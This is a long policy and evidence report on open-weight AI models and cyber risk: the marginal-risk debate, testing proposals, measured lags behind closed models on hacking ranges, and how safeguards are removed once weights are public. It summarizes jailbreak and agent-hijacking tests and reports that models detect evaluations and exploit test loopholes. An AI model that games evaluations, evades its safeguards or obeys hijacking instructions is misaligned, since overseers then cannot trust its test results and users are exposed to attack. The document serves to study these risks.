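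That finding means nobody has shown that the risk is high, which does not establish that it is low. Much of the dispute is about who has to prove their case. Defenders of open release usually want evidence of added harm before accepting a restriction, while people who stress irreversibility want evidence of safety before a developer releases the weights.

The low rating for hacking risk is also more than two years old, and it depended on the assumptions in the sixth row. The open models of early 2024 could not carry out a long attack on their own. Today's can complete parts of one in a simulated network, so somebody has to redo steps 4 to 6 for them. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the risk would change as models and defences did. They also noted that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot account for unforeseen dangers, and does not bring about the cooperation between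 developers and platforms that some defences require.

The US government took up the same standard, marginal risk, five months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was in charge of a report President Biden had ordered on models with widely available weights. NTIA found that public commenters generally agreed on using marginal risk. They included Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, as well as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which does not sell AI.

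NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from open-weight models that were already public. It also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, a point that supporters of the standard do not always repeat.

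On July 30, 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring open models without restricting those then available (*FACT SHEET*, 2024). In the full report, which was more cautious than the fact sheet, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It wanted the government to collect evidence, set a threshold for each risk in advance, and consider acting when a model crossed one. The government could prepare during what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the interval between a closed model reaching an ability and an open one matching it.

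The agency also identified a problem its approach could not solve. Researchers mostly study models that are already released, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release. The report's judgement about the models of 2024 is now dated, but this problem has become worse as models have become more capable.

#### Do defenders really gain more?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the open letter within days in a statement that Anthropic published. He accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained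 materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well.

The signatories could reply that their letter makes this claim about cybersecurity, and that defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. That would defend the claim for hacking, but the signatories would be conceding that the argument does not apply to every danger from the same model, and a developer cannot publish only the part of the weights that helps with cybersecurity.

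### Risk that builds up in small steps

A different objection concerns how people apply the marginal-risk standard rather than the standard itself. If they compare each release only with the one before, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warned that adding one minor marginal risk to another indefinitely could lead to the unintended release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning.

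Suppose that in the hypothetical world with 20 successful attacks a year, each new release raises the number by 10%, and a regulator accepts any release that adds fewer than four attacks. The first release adds two and the eighth adds 3.9, so the regulator approves all eight, and the yearly total rises from 20 to nearly 43. The ninth would add 4.3, but refusing it would not remove the extra attacks, about 23 a year, that the regulator has already accepted.

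*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two ways of measuring. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, after the eighth release there are 23 more attacks than under the pre-AI baseline, but only 3.9 more than under the post-AI one. Both numbers are correct. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and it recommends that developers state their baseline.

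Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that the post-AI figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish the eighth model, because holding it back would prevent 3.9 attacks a year but not the other 19. This reply is much weaker when a government or a group of developers is choosing a rule for the whole series, because a rule could have prevented all 23. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the point in moral terms. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but hardly when everybody's lives are at risk, and that accepting it as normal makes it harder for developers to agree on anything better.

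Small steps can also spread from open models to closed ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the safety policies that thirteen AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate.

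The reasoning behind these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use the other model. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if a company correctly judges how capable the rival model is and how well its safeguards work, and the company may know little about either. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths to do more than they could with either alone. Williams and colleagues also note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

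This means an open release could lead to harm that testing the model cannot detect. If the release of GLM-5.2 led an American company to loosen its own filters, some of the resulting harm would be due to the release, even if no attacker had used GLM-5.2. David Sacks argues for this kind of loosening when he says that American models need no limits on tasks Chinese models perform freely. Loosening filters could also help where they block legitimate defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

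### Deciding model by model

The remaining position treats "open weights" as too broad a category for a single answer:

1. Models differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and most do little that worries anyone.
2. Attackers can retrain a published model, so its danger depends on the worst they could turn it into.
3. Before publication a developer can still delay, alter or withhold a model. Afterwards it cannot.
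4. Defenders who get a model early can repair some of the flaws it finds before attackers have it.
5. Therefore, developers should test capable models under worst-case conditions, withhold the weights of any that cross a set threshold, and give defenders a head start on the rest.

Amodei holds a version of this view, though critics have accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never advocated one. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend), and would exempt weaker models. Whether open models pose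 more danger should, he wrote, "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". A mandatory test would be harder for open models to pass if it took account of retraining. The rule would therefore suit Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to use independent testers but not to reject the tests.

Researchers widely agree on what to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this before its open-weight release in August 2025, as *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers should not release open-weight models without first evaluating them, both with the methods used for closed models and with additional tests for removed safeguards.

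They agree less on which models need the strictest treatment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, which excludes every near-frontier model. Yet by Saxe's argument, a model that trails the frontier by months can still be dangerous because it comes without supervision. A threshold based on what a model can do, regardless of its rank, would avoid excluding such models.

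Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of this approach. The company gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, during the two-week delay before it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find serious flaws in important software, but many organisations take much longer to install a fix, and a partner that learns of a flaw cannot make other companies' customers update their systems.

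The case for waiting to test can be put as a short formula. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, q the chance that tests would reveal it, H the harm that withholding the model would prevent, and C the cost of the delay. If false alarms are rare, testing is worthwhile when

p × q × H > C

With p at 5% and q at 60%, the left side is 3% of H, so testing is worthwhile if H is more than about 33 times the loss from the delay. This condition is easy to meet when the delay is a few weeks and the possible harm is a catastrophe. But H includes only the harm that withholding the model would prevent, so if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, H is close to zero and the test achieves little.

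The main difficulty with leaving the decision to developers is that outsiders can't verify their safety judgments. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises one developer's pre-release assessment as "based on a moving target", because the company applied its own framework without outside oversight. The article adds that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders had no way to check.

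Supporters of testing reply that it should be mandatory and that someone other than the developer should set the standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle path on open weights that keeps the companies that build models separate from the institutes and experts who evaluate them and the governments that enforce the rules. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, since China has its own interest in preventing them. The Singapore Consensus similarly calls the risks of open weights an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders. But there is no agreement yet, and until there is one, no rule will bind the companies most likely to skip the tests.

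Tests can also misjudge a model's risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Others can also improve a model after its weights are published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. This produced the hacking ability that led Z.ai to delay releasing the new model's weights, and anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have tried the same. Few have Z.ai's staff, data or computing power, but a state might, so a test of GLM-5.2 as published would have understated what the release made possible. Testers can reduce this error by fine-tuning a model for harm before publication, but only as far as they can match a future attacker's effort.

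People who favour open release add that even sensible tests have drawbacks. NTIA warned in 2024 that prohibiting releases would limit the research needed to understand the risks. A small company or a university may not be able to afford a long evaluation. Exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes, addresses most of these concerns, but it requires a way to decide which models are weak enough before anyone has tested them thoroughly.

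### Where the positions part

Six questions of fact would settle much of the argument.

One factor is how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. A longer lag gives defenders more time to use the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities before open models can find them. If the lag is short, attackers get nearly the best capabilities without supervision, and there is little time to test anything.

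How much the lag between closed and open models matters depends on whether closed models' safeguards stop attackers. If they do, releasing the weights gives attackers abilities they could not get before. If attackers routinely evade the safeguards, they already had those abilities months earlier, and an open model adds mainly privacy and a lower price. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations, since disrupted by the company, in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and other harm. Supporters of open release can cite this as proof that criminals misuse closed models too, while sceptics can cite it as proof that a closed model's developer can catch them. The report does not settle the disagreement, because it covers only the people Anthropic caught.

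The two sides also disagree about whether misuse has followed release. If near-frontier weights are as dangerous as sceptics fear, attacks using them should become more common in the months after release, and some should succeed where older tools would have failed. A continued absence of such attacks would support the defenders of release, but only if investigators could tell which model an attacker had used.

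Open-release advocates also have to show that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do, and more than they would gain from closed models or vetted access. Evidence that defenders use open models is not enough. The balance between attack and defence may be different for a large bank with its own security team than for a small town's water company.

People who otherwise agree about releasing weights could disagree about biological risk. Someone might judge the added risk of cyberattacks tolerable and still oppose publishing a model that could help make a pandemic virus, because one success could kill millions and defences take so long to build. That conclusion depends on whether near-frontier models substantially help would-be attackers with the practical work or mostly repeat information available in a library.

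Finally, restrictions might not work even if a release is dangerous. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and their weights cross borders as easily as any other file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. If a model has no such chokepoint, governments can only strengthen defences, whichever side is right about the danger.

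## How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They give an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tasks. Estimates from 2026 range from about four to eight months, and testers' estimates for the same model have differed by months.

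### Results up to July 2026

Many tests use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small program or system to find a hidden piece of text. In late 2025 open models were well behind closed ones on these puzzles. In CAISI's tests on the Cybench set, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, then Moonshot's newest, scored 40%. AISI privately tested open models released between January and September of that year and found them six to ten months behind.

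A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, came second with an average of 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished by the end of April, in 2 of 10 attempts.

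In May CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The estimate covered overall ability, including mathematics, science and ordinary programming as well as hacking.

An open model's lag at hacking can differ from its overall lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and relied mainly on two hacking tests. CTF-Archive is a collection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share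 of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 came last on both, but the closed models changed places. GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles than Mythos Preview and built much weaker exploits.

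AISI published its own comparison the same month. It used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, taking a program apart to see how it works, or breaking a cipher. The tasks fall into four levels of difficulty: 18 suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years' experience in security, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

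Both open models were further behind on the range "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines GLM-5.2's results on the narrow tasks and the range. AISI treats the range as the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks a particular skill or loses track of a long job.

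The next open model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot offered as a service on July 16. UK AISI and CAISI published their first joint results a week later, four days before the weights came out. According to the August update of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10.

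K3 was further behind at writing exploits. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The most serious outcome on that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20.

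The institutes called K3 "significantly below" the newest models but did not convert this into months. Earlier results allow a rough estimate. K3's 17 steps are slightly more than the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged, which suggests a lag of about five months. Measured by finishing the range at least once, the lag is less than four months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of K3's weights. Despite these short lags, K3 was more than 11 steps behind July's leading models because closed models had improved so much since spring.

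### One model, several answers

Z.ai narrowed the gap in exploit writing within weeks. In August it announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later also found that the model's exploit-writing ability had more than doubled, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. Z.ai's reported score would put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently.

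Several other groups have compared GLM-5.3 with closed models. Z.ai itself used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can work out how to trigger known flaws in real programs. Anthropic measured how well GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The security company Irregular wrote 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a path into a simulated network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). CAISI and the research group Epoch AI each combined several tests into an index. The Epoch AI estimate is from Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Anthropic, Irregular and CAISI figures below are as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out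 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, run by Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| Working exploits, Anthropic | 12% of attempts | 14% (Mythos) |
| Attack scenarios, Irregular | 3 of 13 completed at least once | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |
| Index, CAISI (September) | About 4 months behind | |
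| Index, Epoch AI (November) | 6–7 months behind | |

By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model released two or three months earlier, while by Irregular's it was far behind OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. These results are compatible because they used different tasks and compared GLM-5.3 with different closed models. Irregular's comparison is the least useful for measuring the lag, since GPT-6 Astra came out after GLM-5.3. Irregular had first seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

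Anthropic's result is awkward for the company, which had restricted Mythos Preview because the model could build exploits. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how closely that competitor matched its own product. CAISI and the Japanese institute also found that GLM-5.3 was a strong hacking model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

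The newest measurement, from December 8, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares the two models on three new ranges, which are harder than "The Last Ones". Both models had the same standard set of hacking tools, no internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. The fullest description of the ranges from outside AISI is in Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

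| Range | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine; 23 steps | Finished 3 of 10; average 20 steps | Finished 2 of 10; average 19 steps |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, without a password; one website is deliberately vulnerable, but the machines have security updates | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 |
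| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no planted way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Moonshot had said it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro, so the company could probably have made the model better at hacking. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to modify it or trick it into cooperating. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

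Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in early November. The lag is between four and five months when measured to the release of the weights, which is the date that matters for unsupervised use. Faisal puts it at about four and a half months.

The lag could also be longer, because it should be measured from the first closed model to reach that level, which may not have been Mythos 5. In June Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, the lag to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights was nearly seven months. AISI's conclusion that the gap has "broadly held" since July is consistent with both figures.

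An open model that matches Mythos 5 still trails the best closed models of December. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Mythos, and OpenAI's latest models are stronger than Mythos 5 on these ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the hardest network in every completed run, finding routes that its designers had not planted. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, had failed every time. Closed models gained this important ability while K3.1 Pro was catching up with Mythos 5.

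### Why the measures disagree

The lag tends to be shortest on narrow tasks, which are brief enough to need little planning and often resemble published exercises that a model may have seen in training. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly reconstructed the original code from memory. Comparing the remembered version with the altered one can reveal the flaw, but this works much less well on a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory does not necessarily favour open models, but it makes puzzle scores a poor guide to either kind's hacking ability.

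Public tests can also overstate the ability of a particular developer's models. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test written by CAISI. That test covered ordinary programming, but public hacking tests can have the same problem.

Writing exploits is more specialised than finding flaws. Many models can see that a program has a flaw, but turning it into reliable control of a modern browser takes a long chain of exact reasoning about how the program uses memory. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 is weak at this because Moonshot may have trained it partly on Claude's answers. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Claude's answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block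 it, so K3 could have picked up Claude's general abilities without its skill at exploits. This is a guess about how Moonshot trained K3, and the test results don't establish it. The explanation matters less after GLM-5.3, in which Z.ai overcame much of GLM-5.2's weakness at writing exploits, whatever its cause, with about two months of further work.

Long attacks are also difficult because small weaknesses accumulate. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack and cannot retry a failed step. Its chance of finishing is 0.98³², or about 52%. At 95% per step, it is about 19%. In practice models can retry, so the drop is smaller, but two models that look almost equal on single tasks can still finish very different numbers of attacks. This may be why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks but almost seven on "The Last Ones".

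An index tries to reduce all this to one figure. CAISI's method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, each model has an ability A, each task has a difficulty B, and

odds of success = 10^((A − B) / 400)

If a model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher has 10 to 1 odds of solving it, or about 91%. The method lets CAISI compare a new model with one tested a year earlier on different tasks. It also treats hacking as a single ability, so a model that is good at puzzles and bad at exploits gets a middling score that depends on how many of each the index contains. Kimi K3's score is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. CAISI and Epoch AI presumably used different tests for GLM-5.3, which could explain the two-to-three-month difference between their estimates.

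The testing conditions favour closed models. CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the filters on. A criminal who cannot get past the filters could therefore get more hacking help from GLM-5.3 than from the public version of Claude or ChatGPT.

### The price of an attack

AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time, using the prices developers advertise for their own services. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about 60% less. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28.

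These figures leave out the tasks on which the cheaper model is less reliable. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either version of Opus, but DeepSeek's model did not get very far. A low price helps an attacker most when the work is many easy jobs, such as trying the same known flaw on thousands of websites.

The $42 for K3.1 Pro covers only successful attacks. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Doing Life, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success costs $42 ÷ 0.3, or $140. On the advanced version, where it succeeded in 1 of 10, each success costs $420. Failures may well cost more, because a stuck model can keep going until it uses up its tokens. Even so, a criminal group could easily afford the attacks.

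The price also assumes that the attacker uses Moonshot's service or a similar one, whose operator could monitor the attack. The attacker could instead run Kimi K3 on a server rented from Runpod, but $42 would cover only about 35 minutes. A long attack would probably take longer, although one server can handle a few attacks at once. An attacker who wants privacy therefore gives up some of the savings.

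### How much ten attempts can show

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a model that usually fails can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Both assumptions are shaky. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 0.3% to 45%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts runs from 2.5% to 99.7%, so the 65% is little more than an illustration. Repeated attempts on a real network also aren't independent. If a model fails because it doesn't know how to get past a certain defence, it will probably fail there again. The owner may also notice the first attempt and change the passwords before the second.

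Similarly, K3.1 Pro's three successes to Mythos 5's two do not show that the Chinese model is better. If both had a true success rate of 25%, their totals over ten attempts would differ by at least one about four times in five. The average number of steps is somewhat more informative, because an attempt that fails at step 22 counts for more than one that fails at step 2. The averages on Doing Life were also close, at 20 and 19, which supports AISI's description of the models as "comparable". But AISI says that 10 to 12 attempts per range cannot rule out modest differences, and it did not test exploit writing, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

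### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model can try one noisy method after another until something works. The new ranges do include antivirus software, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 bypassed.

Most of the ranges also don't test whether a model can break into a network. "The Last Ones" and Doing Life start with the attacker already inside. A real attacker may first need a stolen password, a convincing fake email or an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing machine. Doing Life Advanced includes this stage, but the attacker enters through a website that was made vulnerable on purpose. K3.1 Pro's success there is the best evidence so far that an open model can complete an attack that starts outside the network, but it succeeded in only one run.

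"The Last Ones" and both versions of Doing Life also contain a working route that their designers planted. A real network may have no such route, or may have several that its owner doesn't know about. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on Zero Energy, which has no planted route, and this suggests that planting one matters a great deal. But Zero Energy also has stronger security, so it isn't clear whether that or the missing route stopped them. The new ranges also lack cloud services, which many companies now depend on.

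In some ways, the tests may understate what the models can do in practice. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit in April, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The tests also measure what a model can do without human help. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of "The Last Ones", but a moderately skilled person might have got it past the obstacle and let it continue. For that person, the time the model saves on the steps it can do may matter more than whether it can finish alone.

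The evidence suggests that by December 2026 the best open models could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by themselves, once someone had given them a way in. UK AISI and CAISI said much the same of Kimi K3 in August, and K3.1 Pro extended this ability to networks with basic protections. No published test shows an open model defeating a well-secured network monitored by people.

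### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected defenders. They had 143 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 builds exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview.

The lag is long enough for a large software company to fix many flaws in its own products, but not for all its customers to install the fixes. Organisations without access to the closed model have less time, because they can start only when the fixes reach them. Published lags are measured from the closed model's release to the open model's, so they leave out any time a developer spent using its new model internally. If the closed model's developer shares it with defenders before release, they have longer than the lag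 to prepare.

An organisation that waits for official tests of an open model will usually be too late. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights were released. Results for closed models give earlier notice. Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra by late October 2026, and a lag of four to seven months would suggest that an open model of similar ability will arrive between late February and late May 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed ones during 2027.

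Such a forecast assumes that the next few months will resemble the last few. In July AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. K3.1 Pro has since reached that level on the ranges, which makes the assumption more plausible for the next jump. Open models could still fall behind if GPT-6 Astra's abilities depend on far more computing power than Chinese developers have, or if those developers keep their strongest models closed.

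Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same distance behind closed ones. In spring 2026, an open model six months behind could not finish "The Last Ones". An open model six months behind in spring 2027 may be able to break into networks like Zero Energy, which has no planted weakness to repair.

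## What happens to safeguards once the weights are public

To compare hacking abilities, CAISI and AISI had the filters on the American models switched off. GLM-5.2 had no filters to switch off, because CAISI had downloaded the weights and was running the model on its own servers. An attacker can do the same, which leaves only the safeguards the developer trained into the weights, and the attacker can change the weights.

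### Filters, bans and refusals

Filters, monitoring and account bans are not in the weight files. A developer can publish a filter alongside a model, which helps an honest company offering the model to customers, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls such tools trivial to disable.

A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it about hacking, chemistry and disease. The developer later trains it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. This later training mostly affects when the model uses its knowledge, and leaves the knowledge largely in place. Removing the refusals therefore takes much less work than teaching the model a dangerous subject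 from scratch. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

Retraining a very large model takes more hardware than running it, so most users of Kimi K3 could not easily retrain it themselves. But only one person has to succeed, because others can then copy the modified weights as easily as the originals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. The same paper cites experiments in which fine-tuning for a harmless purpose brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe.

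### How much the open models refused

An attacker who wants to use an open model for hacking may have few safeguards to remove. UK AISI said safeguards left its July tests of open models "largely unimpeded". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering a program, but it complied after a few more attempts. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network. K3.1 Pro later refused none of AISI's tasks.

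The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. It refused most of the 30 requests for help with hacking that CAISI wrote, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, in which it had up to 300 turns to build an exploit for a real flaw. A working exploit is at least as useful to a criminal as an answer to a single question, but the ExploitBench tasks did not mention a criminal purpose. If refusals depend on a stated purpose, an attacker can avoid most of them by not stating it.

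GLM-5.2 held up better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model it tested, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests. The jailbreak also tended to make its responses less detailed. CAISI separately tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document to take over someone else's agent. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also appeared to withstand more rounds of automated attack than the other open models, though fewer than the American closed ones.

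People who download a model can train away its resistance to jailbreaks, which restricts how they use it. They are likely to leave its resistance to hijacking in place, because it protects them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals intact, and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Models with their refusals removed

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a benchmark of 27 models (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Only four of the models were closed, and somebody had already removed the refusals from two of the open ones. The organisation tested the models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activity, each a single question in English with no follow-up. It recorded whether the model refused and whether its response gave more help than a web search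 easily would.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
| Compliance before and after the user described the same request as research | 17% and 42% |
| Compliance by the two models without refusals | 89% and 100% |

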